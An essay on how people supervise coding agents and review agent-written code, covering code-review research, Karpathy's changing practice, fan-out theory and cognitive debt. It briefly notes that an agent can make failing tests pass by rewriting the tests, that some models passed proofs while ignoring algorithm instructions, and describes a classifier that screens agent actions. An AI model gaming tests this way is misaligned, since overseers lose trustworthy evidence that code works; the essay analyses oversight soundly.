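# Human supervision of coding agents: unattended runs and the review of agent-written code

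## Coding agents, pull requests and the purposes of code review

A coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it determines that a programming task is done. A developer describes the task in ordinary language, the agent returns changed code, and someone then has to decide whether to add that code to the product. Human supervision of coding agents is the work that goes into that decision, which can include agreeing on a plan, watching the agent's steps, reading the code, or arranging other checks instead of reading it. It has become a separate subject because agents can work alone for minutes or hours and return more code than a person can comfortably read.

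The model itself only produces text. A surrounding program gives it access to files and a command line, runs the commands it writes and returns the output to it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls this program the harness. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a harness with a Claude model inside. Most people call the model and harness together an "agent."

### From autocomplete to agents

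The first widely used AI coding tools, most notably GitHub Copilot in 2021, completed the line or function a programmer was typing. Programmers could check the code a little at a time, reading each suggestion before accepting it. Chat assistants, which followed at the end of 2022, could write a whole file, but the programmer still had to copy the code into place and try it out.

Coding agents took over the work of copying code and trying it out. Claude Code started as a side project of the Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny, and within two months the whole company was using it, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly. Anthropic released it to the public in early 2025. OpenAI's agent, Codex, came out that April, according to *The Shift to Agentic AI* by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues. GitHub, the largest site for hosting shared code, presented an agent at Microsoft's Build conference the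 same year. The software company Tessl collected early reactions to GitHub's agent, which included praise and a fear that programmers would end up rubber-stamping its code.

These early agents were quick but often left the job unfinished. In November 2025 Addy Osmani, who then worked on developer tools at Google, described the "70% problem" in a session published as Zed's *AI's 70% Problem* (2025). He said AI rapidly produced most of a solution, but the rest (rare cases, security and fitting the code into a running product) stayed as hard as ever. By June 2026 Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, was calling agents "extraordinarily good now", and he thought the hard part of engineering had moved from writing code to deciding whether to trust it. The jump in reliability came between those two statements, around the end of 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also changed how he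 programmed. Osmani's impressions are weak evidence for a date, but the volume of agents' work rose steeply soon afterwards. Rojas (2026) reported in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that agents opened 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026 and over 40% in September.

In late 2026 agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who set at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, as reported in Ducellier's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google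 Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Both companies produced their own figures, and neither figure measures how closely anyone read the code.

### One task, from instruction to merge

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to fix a project's failing tests. A test is a small program that runs one part of the product and compares the result with the expected one. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the steps an agent might take: run the tests to see which ones fail, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The agent repeats the process if any tests still fail, and otherwise stops and returns control to the developer.

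A run lasts from the instruction to the moment the agent stops. In an unattended run, no person watches or approves the steps. Tests that pass at the end of a run are evidence that the code works, but only for the behavior they cover, and an agent can also make a failing test pass by rewriting the test.

The developer now has a diff, the list of lines that the change adds to and removes from the code. The diff exists only on a branch, a separate line of work that doesn't affect anyone else's copy. To merge the diff, or make it part of the shared code base, developers usually open a pull request (PR), a proposal that others can discuss and approve. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the parts of a PR: a conversation, the history of the branch, the changed files with room for comments on single lines, and the results of automatic checks. These checks run the project's tests, build the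 program from its source and scan it for security flaws. Many projects also set conditions for merging, and Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists the common ones as an approving review from at least one other collaborator and a pass on every required check. The merge button stays disabled until the PR meets these conditions.

An agent can also open the pull request. On GitHub, a developer assigns a written task to the Copilot agent, which works on it, opens a pull request and adds the developer as a reviewer. The developer may first ask for a review from an AI reviewer, a model that reads a pull request and comments on it or approves it. Copilot's comments usually arrive within 30 seconds. The developer then reads the diff and merges the pull request, corrects the code by hand, or comments on what to fix, which sends the agent back to work on the same branch. An agent-written PR is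 a pull request whose code came mainly from a coding agent, whoever submitted it.

When a project requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked GitHub's coding agent for the work does not count, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, so someone else has to review the work. The rule in effect treats the requester as the author, even though the requester may never have read the code.

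### Before, during and after the run

A person can step in at three points, the first of which is before the agent writes any code. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a plan mode for Claude Code, in which the agent reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a proposal without editing the source code. The developer can edit the proposal, ask for a different one or approve it. A wrong approach is easy to correct at this stage because nothing has been built on it yet, but a sound plan can still lead to bad code.

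During a run in manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer can halt the agent with one key press, or type a correction without halting it, which the model receives once the current commands finish. Claude Code also saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the developer can rewind. Rewinding restores only files, so it cannot undo a change to a remote database or a release that has already gone out.

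Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode instead of manual mode. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place. Anthropic warns that auto mode "reduces permission prompts but does not guarantee safety". The classifier blocks actions that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar systems, or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. It can let through a clumsy or mistaken edit to the right file, because such an edit does none of these things. A developer who has stopped answering prompts will then see the edit only in review, after the run.

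Most of the verification burden, the time and effort a person spends checking that AI-written code is correct, then falls on that last point. Some teams also have a model review the code there before a person does. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes the Claude Code team as saying that Claude has reviewed and fixed most of its changes at least once before anyone asks a human to look. Elsewhere, review remains largely manual, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026).

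### What code review was for

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change before it is merged. Formal code review dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan described the code inspection, a planned meeting at which the author and reviewers went through the code line by line looking for defects. Inspections found defects, but they were slow and hard to schedule. Open-source projects, whose members rarely worked in the same place, reviewed changes by email instead. Companies later moved to what researchers call modern code review, which is informal, takes place in a software tool at a time that suits the reviewer, and covers only the diff.

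In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied whether the lighter kind of review still found defects at Microsoft. They observed and interviewed 17 developers and testers, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by content. Finding defects was the top motive for 44% of the programmers and 44% of the managers, but only 14% of the comments concerned a defect. Most of those pointed to small logic errors, such as a wrong condition or an overlooked case. Five of the 570 comments concerned security. Another 29% proposed improvements to code that already worked, such as clearer names, better coding habits or the removal of dead code.

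Bacchelli and Bird attribute this to reviewers often not understanding the change well enough. Programmers rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding, and 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review. Interviewees complained of colleagues who commented on formatting but missed a security problem in the same code. Bacchelli and Bird concluded that "relying on code review in this way for quality assurance may be fraught." However, the study counted the comments reviewers wrote but not the defects they missed, and a single comment that prevents a serious fault may be worth more than many comments about naming.

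Google adopted code review for a different reason, mainly to make developers write code that other developers could understand, according to the early employee who introduced it, whom Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) interviewed for *Modern Code Review*. Review also made it likely that more than one person would know each piece of code, so the knowledge stayed when somebody left. When the researchers asked 44 engineers about one of their recent changes, only two said that the comments had found a bug, but all 44 agreed that code review at Google was valuable. At Microsoft, all but one of the interviewees mentioned learning without being asked about it, although just 8% of the surveyed programmers ranked it as their first motive.

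The spread of knowledge is harder to measure than comments on defects, but Sadowski and colleagues tried to measure it using the review logs. Engineers in their first year received more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving engineers, and engineers had seen clearly more files than they had edited. Both findings are consistent with review teaching people the code base, but the first could also arise if reviewers check changes less closely when they trust the colleague who wrote them.

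The third purpose of review is to make someone answerable for the change. Google splits this responsibility into three approvals, according to the code review chapter of its book on software engineering. Another engineer confirms that the code is understandable and does what its author claims, an owner of that part of the code base agrees to accept it, and someone with a qualification in the programming language approves the style. One reviewer usually gives all three. Similarly, managers at Microsoft told Bacchelli and Bird that nobody should be able to change the code in secret. A developer quoted in Engineering Enablement's *What are code reviews even for* gave "my approval puts my name on it" as a reason for not leaving the final review to AI.

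In both classic studies, the researchers could assume that a person was responsible for the code. Sadowski and colleagues excluded changes made by automated processes, so nearly every change they counted had a human author who could explain it. When an agent writes a PR, the reviewer may be the first person to understand the change, and perhaps nobody will understand it if the reviewer only skims it.

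How much of a change a reviewer can understand depends partly on its size, and most changes at Google were small. Across about 9 million changes from 2014 to 2016, Sadowski and colleagues found a median of 24 modified lines. Most changes had a single reviewer, and the median review was finished in less than four hours, compared with roughly 15 to 24 hours in earlier studies of other companies' projects. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing, or very roughly forty minutes per change. The number of comments rose slowly with the length of the change, peaking at an average of 12.5 for changes of around 1,250 lines, or one comment per hundred lines. Earlier studies that Sadowski and colleagues cite found that larger changes received fewer useful comments and waited longer for approval.

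These are correlations, and large changes may differ from small ones in more than length. Google still strongly encouraged developers to make small, incremental changes, and exempted only large deletions and automated refactoring, which rewrites code mechanically without changing what the program does. The exemption makes sense because a reviewer can judge a mechanical rewrite largely by judging the rule behind it. A thousand-line diff from a coding agent usually has no such rule, so a reviewer has to read the diff to understand it.

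## Karpathy's argument for small changes, and how his practice changed

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla, argued against thousand-line diffs in a June 2025 talk to students at a startup school. Earlier that year he had coined the term "vibe coding" for prompting a model and accepting whatever code comes back. But in a March reply to Willison, he wrote that he usually still looked at the code, added complexity slowly and tried to learn how the pieces worked.

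### The person as the bottleneck

In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy divided programming with AI into generation, which the model does, and verification, which the person does. The two alternate, so the slower one limits the speed of the work. He said a thousand-line diff was "not useful to me" because, although a model could produce it almost instantly, he still had to make sure that it did the right thing, contained no bugs and introduced no security holes.

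Karpathy suggested two ways to speed up the loop. The first was to let people check changes visually. Checking takes less effort when an editor shows added lines in green and deleted lines in red, with one key to accept and another to reject, than when the changes are described in text. The second was to keep the AI "on the leash" by asking for one small, concrete thing at a time. He also advised spending longer on the instruction, since a vague one often leads to code that fails the check, and the loop starts again.

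Karpathy thought programmers should choose how much autonomy to give the AI according to the task. He called this choice the autonomy slider and illustrated it with Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. At the lowest setting, Cursor completes the line the programmer is typing. At higher settings it rewrites a selected passage, then a whole file, and at the highest an agent may change anything in the project. Karpathy expected people to move the slider up over roughly a decade as models improved.

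Karpathy's caution came partly from his experience with self-driving cars. In 2013 a friend at Waymo took him on a half-hour drive around Palo Alto that needed no human intervention, and he concluded that the technology was about to arrive. Twelve years later the cars still relied on a good deal of human help. *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (Wang, 2025) records the lesson as he put it to programmers: "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()", meaning that a product has to work every time, while a demonstration only has to work once.

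### A design the agents kept undoing

By October Karpathy had a detailed example from writing nanochat, which he had just released. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code cover every step of building a small chatbot and took him a little over a month. Coding agents had helped little because, as he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, they kept mistaking an unusual design for a usual one.

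Karpathy's main example was code for training a model on eight graphics processors. Each processor calculates corrections to the model from different data, and the processors must combine these corrections to keep their copies of the model identical. PyTorch, a library for training models, includes a component for this called Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy thought he didn't need it and had written his own routine inside the step that updates the model. The agents kept trying to bring the standard component back. They also added unnecessary error handling and used outdated functions. He could have cleaned all this up, but he judged the agents "not net useful" for the job.

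A reviewer would have struggled to catch this mistake. Most programmers would expect the standard component there, and code that used it would probably have trained the model correctly and passed its tests. Only someone who knew what Karpathy wanted could tell that the change was wrong, and even they could easily have missed it in a thousand-line diff.

Agents did help with two parts of nanochat. They wrote some of the code that generates a report, where a bug would do little harm. They also helped with the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces for the model, by rewriting it in Rust, a programming language Karpathy was still learning. He felt safe doing this because he had tests and a version in another language that he fully understood. So even in October 2025, he would accept code he could not read fluently if he could check it some other way.

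For everything else he preferred autocomplete, because he could show the model what he wanted faster by typing the first few letters in the right place than by describing it in English. He complained that the industry was pretending agents were amazing, and said, "It's slop." In code, slop usually means work that appears to run but is bloated, brittle or not understood by anyone. Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*, quotes him as fearing "mountains of slop accumulating across software" and more security breaches.

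Karpathy's argument for small changes partly reflects the project he was working on. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz presumed that Karpathy sets a very high bar for code and works on problems that are unusually hard for models. I think this is true of nanochat, which exists so that people can learn from it.

 Code for a company's internal tools rarely needs such exact arrangement.

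Kellogg (2025), in *AI generated code is slop, and that's a good thing*, accepted Karpathy's word "slop" but rejected the complaint, arguing that all code should be slop, including code that people write. He borrowed his definition from an essay in which slop is filler, such as a college essay written in a hurry the night before the deadline. Filler is a fault in an essay because readers want something new, but a programmer who takes over a code base wants plain, unsurprising code. By this standard, the agents had good reason to prefer the standard component in nanochat, since far more programmers know it than will ever know Karpathy's routine. But plain code can still be bloated, and a reviewer has to read through needless error handling even when it is predictable.

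### What the argument rests on

Karpathy never set his argument out step by step, but his statements from 2025 and early 2026 supply five premises:

1. A person answers for the code, whoever or whatever wrote it.
2. People do not read faster because models write faster.
3. The errors that remain are mostly misunderstandings, which look like ordinary code.
4. People stop understanding a code base when they stop reading it.
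5. Errors that nobody removes pile up, and later work builds on them.

If all five hold, nobody should accept more code at once than they can check and keep in mind.

The same person is responsible for the code however good the model is, but better models may change what that person needs to do. Taking responsibility for code requires evidence that it works, and reading it is only one way to get that evidence. Willison expects contributors to test a change by hand and to include an automated test that fails if someone reverts the change. He also wants the agent to prove that its code works before a person spends time on it.

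How fast a developer can read code depends on how closely they followed the work, not on the model. The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2026) recommends treating the AI as "a really fast typist" and spending at least some time reading every edit as it appears, because nobody minds reading code they have just written. After an unattended run, the developer has to read the code without having followed the edits. The agent can explain its diff, but a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the code is correct. Karpathy (2026) described spending four hours improving an argument with a model's help until it seemed entirely convincing. He then asked the model to argue the opposite, and it convinced him of that instead.

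The premise about misunderstandings depends most on models being weak, because a better model misreads an unusual design less often. But no instruction covers everything, so any agent has to fill gaps with assumptions or ask, and some gaps concern things only the developer knows.

Programmers could understand their code even less as models improve, because fewer failures will force them to look at it. Karpathy told Patel that building something from scratch exposes gaps in knowledge that the builder was unaware of, and he advised people studying nanochat to rebuild it without copying and pasting. Programmers also rely on libraries they have never read, but other people maintain those libraries and are responsible for them. Even maintained libraries can become unsafe. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of axios, a library with 300 million downloads a week. Karpathy found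 an unaffected version on his own computer and wrote that he would have been compromised if he had installed the same tool that day.

The programmer Mario Zechner argues that errors build up once no human slows them down. Someone who writes code by hand can add only so many mistakes in a day, and often runs into them soon while working on the same files. Whether better models help depends on how much more code people merge. If a new model makes a fifth as many errors per thousand lines but its users merge ten times as many lines, the code base takes in twice as many errors as before.

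### From autocomplete to delegation

Karpathy's habits changed within weeks of the October interview. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in November 2025 he did about 80% of his coding by hand and 20% with agents, and that in December the proportions were reversed. The article contrasts this with his October verdict that agents "just don't work". The reversal was smaller than the headline suggests, because in the interview he was talking about agents that could do an employee's job, a definition that Willison remarked on at the time, and he already used Claude Code and Codex daily.

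In notes from January 2026, part of which a reader copied into a discussion on the news site frontpage, Karpathy called the new way of working a huge improvement. He still advised programmers to watch agents "like a hawk" on any code they cared about. He wrote that the models now made conceptual errors, like a hasty junior developer, instead of simple syntax errors. Most often, they made a wrong assumption and carried on without checking it. They also failed to ask when confused, left dead code behind, and sometimes changed comments or code unrelated to the task. Written instructions had not fixed any of these problems. Karpathy worked with a few Claude Code sessions on the left of his screen and a code editor on the right, where he read and corrected the code.

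Karpathy also reported that agents would write 1,000 lines of brittle code, then cut it to 100 as soon as he suggested a simpler way, leaving him much less to read. But he had to see the simpler way first, which takes the kind of understanding he feared losing. In the same notes he admitted that his ability to write code by hand was slowly declining, though he regarded reading code as a separate skill.

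By February he sounded more confident. Coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", he wrote in a post that Willison reproduces. His example, as The Decoder describes it, was a dashboard for analyzing video that would have taken him a weekend to build three months earlier. He typed the task in English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solved problems along the way and delivered the finished dashboard. In March he told the podcast host Sarah Guo that he had probably not typed a line of code since December, according to an online summary titled *Karpathy*. He now ran several agents at once, with one building a feature while others did research or planning.

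Also in March he released autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model, runs an experiment and looks for improvements. It worked on the code of nanochat, which agents had been little help in writing the previous autumn. Fortune (2026) reports that the setup confined the agent to 630 lines of Python, and that Karpathy acknowledged the work would be "a lot more complex at scale". Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, ran a variant of autoresearch on Liquid, the company's page-template software. About 120 automated experiments produced 93 commits, or saved changes, and made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmarks. Willison credits Liquid's 974 existing tests with making such work possible.

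On April 20 Karpathy spoke at *AI Ascent 2026*, a conference run by the investment firm Sequoia. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy could no longer remember when he had last corrected an agent's code. But he also said, "You can outsource your thinking, but you can't outsource your understanding." He still saw himself as a bottleneck, because to direct the agents he had to know what he was building and why it was worth building.

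He no longer used "understanding" to mean knowing every line. According to notes on the talk, titled *Andrej Karpathy — From Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering*, he had forgotten small differences between the commands of two programming libraries because the agent kept track of them. He thought a person still had to know how the underlying system works and supply the design, the specification and the judgment. He also proposed a new kind of job interview, in which a candidate uses agents to build a large, secure web application and ten more agents then try to break into it. The interviewer would learn how well the application withstood the attacks without having to read its code.

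The essay *The Productivity Tip* says Karpathy contradicted his claim that he no longer corrects agents by telling another story in the same talk. An agent working on MenuGen, his app that illustrates restaurant menus, had made a senseless assumption about reusing email addresses, and he said the result could have been catastrophic had he not caught it. The claim and the story are compatible if he no longer corrects lines of code and still checks assumptions, but then the app's safety depends on his noticing the bad ones.

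The latest Karpathy statement that Willison quotes is from June 2026, after the release of Claude Fable 5. In it, Karpathy wrote that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap" and that people could now ask for almost anything, including ten times as many tests.

### How large a change is now acceptable

Karpathy's experience refutes his October 2025 view that agents were of little use on demanding code. It is weaker evidence against his argument for small changes, because he mainly reported that he had stopped typing. In June 2025 he described checking as the bottleneck, and someone who has stopped typing code may still read a lot of it.

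Karpathy did start to accept much larger pieces of work, mostly where something other than reading the code could catch a failure or where a failure would do little harm. Autoresearch had a measured result to improve, and a fault in a weekend dashboard does little harm. In April 2026 he wrote that a top model could spend an hour restructuring an entire code base, and he attributed this partly to training on tasks with automatic checks, such as whether the tests pass. It is much harder to check automatically whether a person can follow the resulting code, so there is less reason to expect the same progress in readability.

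Kent Beck, a programmer known for his work on software design, argues in *Mind-sized Chunks* that because software keeps growing and the human mind does not, designers have to divide software into pieces that a person can hold in mind. In *Chunk Size*, he adds that smaller pieces have drawbacks as well as benefits. Beck was writing about the parts of a program, but his point also applies to diffs. Karpathy used to hold lines of code in his head and now holds goals, designs and assumptions, each of which can stand for hundreds of lines. This works as long as the code matches the design, which the MenuGen agent's code did not.

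Programmers did something similar long ago when they stopped reading the machine instructions that compilers produce from their code, a comparison Karpathy drew in October. But a compiler follows fixed rules, while an English instruction is open to interpretation, so two agents can turn the same sentence into programs that behave differently but may both pass the tests. Developers therefore have more reason to check an agent's interpretation than a compiler's output, even when the agent writes excellent code.

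All of this evidence comes from one expert, who worked mostly on small projects of his own and didn't count the errors he missed. He cannot recall the last time he corrected an agent, which could mean that agents make fewer mistakes or that he checks their work less closely. The half-hour run that impressed him in February 2026 also resembles his half-hour ride in a self-driving car in 2013, which went perfectly but from which he could learn little about how often such rides would fail.

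## Theory: how many agents one person can check

When one person has to check everything, the number of agents worth running depends on G, the minutes an agent works before it needs the person, and R, the minutes of attention each run then takes, including giving the next instruction. While one agent works for G minutes, the person can deal with G/R others, so one person can keep about 1 + G/R agents busy. This number is called the fan-out. Any agents beyond it only add to the finished work waiting for review, because the person can still check at most one result every R minutes.

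The formula comes from research on controlling several robots at once. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich called G the neglect time, which is how long an operator can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and R the interaction effort. Each robot takes R/(G + R) of the operator's time, and fan-out is one divided by that fraction. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, treat the result as an upper bound for identical, independent robots. Coding agents often depend on each other, for example when two edit the same file. The formula also assumes that the person never rests, switches between agents instantly and always has another task to hand out.

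This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s. If 1% of a job can't be split between processors, no number of processors can make the job more than 100 times faster. With coding agents, the person's attention is the part that can't be split, so the greatest possible speed-up over one agent is (G + R)/R, which equals the fan-out. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, draws the same comparison and advises people to run only as many agents as they can properly review, which he puts in the low single digits for most people. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you* (2026) predicts that people will keep adding agents until coordinating them becomes the bottleneck, because any time they save will fill up with more work.

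### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, an agent works for 20 minutes and changes 1,000 lines, which its user reads at 400 lines an hour. Reading them takes 150 minutes (R) and fan-out is 1.13, so extra agents can raise the user's output by at most 13%.

| How the user checks | Run (G) | Attention (R) | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all 1,000 lines | 20 min | 150 min | 1.13 |
| Relies mainly on good tests | 20 min | 10 min | 3 |
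| Relies mainly on good tests, longer run | 120 min | 10 min | 13 |
| Reads all 6,000 lines of the longer run | 120 min | 900 min | 1.13 |

Longer runs increase fan-out only if checking time doesn't grow with them. When the user reads every line, the length of the run cancels out, and fan-out is one plus the user's reading speed divided by the agent's writing speed. It therefore stays below two whenever the agent writes faster than the user reads. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that agents generate output five to seven times faster than people can read or comprehend it, which would put fan-out between 1.14 and 1.2.

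Tests raise fan-out a great deal in this example, partly because it leaves out the time spent writing them. If the user spends an hour writing tests that serve only one 20-minute run, R is 70 minutes and fan-out is about 1.3. Olsen and Goodrich made a similar point about an imaginary robot that takes its orders in formal logic. The robot might work alone for a long time, but writing the orders could take so much effort that the operator would be worse off. Writing tests is worth the time when many runs share them, as with Liquid's existing tests at Shopify.

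### What happened with robots

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the formula in 2004 with races in which people steered simulated robots through a maze to find targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured the average number moving. The average was 1.46 for robots that stopped at every obstacle, 2.94 for robots that bounced off obstacles and 5.11 for robots that planned a way around them. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the average for the planning robots was 9.09. More capable robots and easier tasks both raised fan-out, as the formula predicts.

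But the researchers' first estimates of neglect time were much too high. They had measured how long a robot could run by itself, but people stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and set nearer goals for robots they didn't trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore separates how long a robot can operate alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In that study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated what people achieved. Similarly, if a developer checks a two-hour run every ten minutes, G would be ten minutes, however capable the agent is.

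Coding agents probably fit the formula less well than the robots did. In the maze, a robot had either touched a target or not, so nobody had to check its work. The operators spent their time steering, whereas a developer spends much of R finding out whether the agent did the task.

### Faults that get through

The formula counts only minutes, so careless checking raises fan-out. Suppose the 1,000 lines contain 10 faults, and careful reading takes 150 minutes and misses 3 of them, while hurried reading takes 50 minutes and misses 7. Hurried reading raises fan-out from 1.13 to 1.4 and lets the user check three times as many changes in the same time. But the number of faults that enter the code base per hour of checking rises sevenfold, from 1.2 to 8.4.

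Hurried reading saves 100 minutes but lets four more faults through, so it saves time overall only if a fault takes less than 25 minutes to fix later. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, include such rework in a mathematical model of a team that reviews AI output. In their model, each extra hour of review catches fewer errors than the last, and missed errors can come back as work for the same team. They show that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if it handles enough of the tasks and if review plus expected rework takes less human time than doing a task by hand.

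Their model also covers waiting. When tasks arrive at random, the average wait is proportional to ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of the reviewers' time already in use. That factor is 1 when reviewers are busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. Waits grow further when tasks vary a lot in length, since one change that takes days to repair holds up everything behind it. A developer who runs 1 + G/R agents is busy 100% of the time, so if colleagues also keep sending pull requests, the line grows without limit. The line is shorter for someone who checks only their own agents, because each agent stops while it waits. Even then, it makes sense to run fewer agents than the formula allows. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo likewise suggests that robot operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity.

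Bartolucci and Vivo also find that, in their model, a long line of waiting changes gives reviewers a good reason to check less. Every minute spent on one change delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to limit the total harm will let more changes through unread and spend less time on the rest. Review would then weaken as agents produced more, even if every reviewer was conscientious. Real reviewers may behave differently. A team could test this by planting known errors in the work awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes.

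### Switching, vigilance and trust

R goes up as people add agents. Olsen and Goodrich split interaction effort into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do, and giving the command. They expected the first two parts to grow with the number of robots, and thought that understanding the situation was probably the main limit on fan-out, however capable robots became. If switching adds 5 minutes to a 10-minute check, fan-out for a 20-minute run drops from 3 to 2.3.

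In *Your parallel Agent limit* (2026), Osmani writes that he also has to remember how far to trust each agent. When he loses track, he rereads everything that agent produced. His own limit is three or four agents, though he finds the scope of each task matters more than the count. Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents* suggests starting with two or three sessions and adding more only while review keeps up. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* reports that Claude Code users mostly run one or two. This fits the theory but could also reflect habit or cost.

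Long and colleagues built a tool to reduce the effort of switching between agents. It helps developers divide work into tasks that don't conflict, records what each agent has done and shows which agent needs attention. Sixteen developers did short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tickets at a 63% higher rate and supervised an average of one more agent at peak. However, they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The tool seems to have made it easier to choose an agent and catch up with it, but no easier to judge its work.

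Watching agents closely doesn't solve this, because people are bad at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may "expand rather than eliminate" problems with its human operator, who remains responsible when something abnormal happens. According to a passage from the paper reproduced in *Ironies of automation* (2020), people can keep effective visual attention on something for only about half an hour when very little happens. More reliable agents make this worse, since there is less to notice. The limit applies most directly to watching a run. Someone reading a diff can at least set the pace and take breaks.

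People also check automation less when it usually works, which psychologists call automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that it occurs when several tasks compete for people's attention. Anyone running several agents is in that position, so the share of faults they catch may fall with each agent they add. The worked example kept that share fixed.

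There is still little evidence from programming. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), which used scalp electrodes to measure brain activity, found a higher mental load when people used a coding agent than when they used AI that doesn't act by itself. Those who used the agent on an old code base also reported more trust in AI than the other participants. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for habituation among reviewers in AI code review and found signs of it in their behavior, but not the expected decline in the language of their comments. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that nearly all the research it cites on human oversight predates agents that work for long stretches, and that few people have tested whether the findings apply to these agents.

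### Understanding that the code does not contain

A fault-free change can still leave the code's owners worse off if none of them understands it. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that programmers mainly produce a theory of the program, meaning their understanding of how it works and why they built it that way. The code and its documentation convey only part of this theory.

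*Programming as Theory Building* gives the example of a compiler that one group had written and another wanted to extend. The second group was highly motivated and had the full code and documentation. In several major cases it still proposed patches that ignored what the compiler could already do and "effectively destroyed its power and simplicity". The first group spotted these cases instantly and found simple solutions within the existing design. Similarly, the agents that worked on nanochat could read all the code but kept undoing Karpathy's design.

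Naur argued that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. The program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. Researchers now use the term cognitive debt for a similar loss of understanding through AI, and *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) defines it by reference to Naur. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) describes it as building up across a team over time. According to *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which draws on practitioners' accounts, it can go unnoticed while tests pass and features ship, and code review reveals it only if reviewers ask about reasoning and assumptions. Replacing a 150-minute reading with a 10-minute look at test results may therefore put off some of the work until the code needs changing.

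Naur was writing when only people could modify programs. If an agent can make any change its users ask for without damaging the design, a program that no person understands is still alive by his test. His compiler example is a reason to doubt that agents can do this, because the second group also had everything in writing. But agents can read far more than that group could, and programmers can inform them better by writing down the reasons for their designs as well as the results.

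### When checking is cheaper than writing

One reason to expect fan-out to rise is the common claim that checking a solution is easier than producing it. This is clearly true of some problems. Finding the two prime factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply them to check the answer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) notes that studies of language models usually find the same pattern, and that common methods of training and using the models rely on it. In programming, the claim holds when a decisive test exists. If a program crashes on a particular file, opening the file again shows within seconds whether the agent has fixed that crash, however long the agent worked on it.

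Someone still has to write the test, which can be harder than writing the code. *VeriContest* (2026) gave models programming problems in plain language and asked for either code or a formal specification, a precise statement of what correct code must do. GPT-5.5 got the code right 97.5% of the time and the specification 57.2%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 95.4% and 27.2%. *VeriScale* (2026) also found specifications harder than code. Stronger models have come out since. Part of the gap may come from training, where models see far fewer formal specifications than programs.

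A weak specification makes checking easy but nearly useless. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) warns that a mathematical proof of correctness has the same weakness, since it shows only that the code meets the specification it was given. *AlgoVeri* (2026) found that some models wrote programs that passed such proofs but ignored instructions about which algorithm to use.

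A person can also spend less time checking by handing the work to other agents. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for handing over all of it, because human review cannot keep up and provides "no genuine assurance" anyway. The worked example supports the claim that human review cannot keep up. But *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) asks what independent evidence remains if one model writes a change and another approves it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) describes some developers who already respond to this problem by having models from different companies audit each other. This can catch mistakes that one model tends to make and another doesn't, but both models may lack a fact that only the developer knows.

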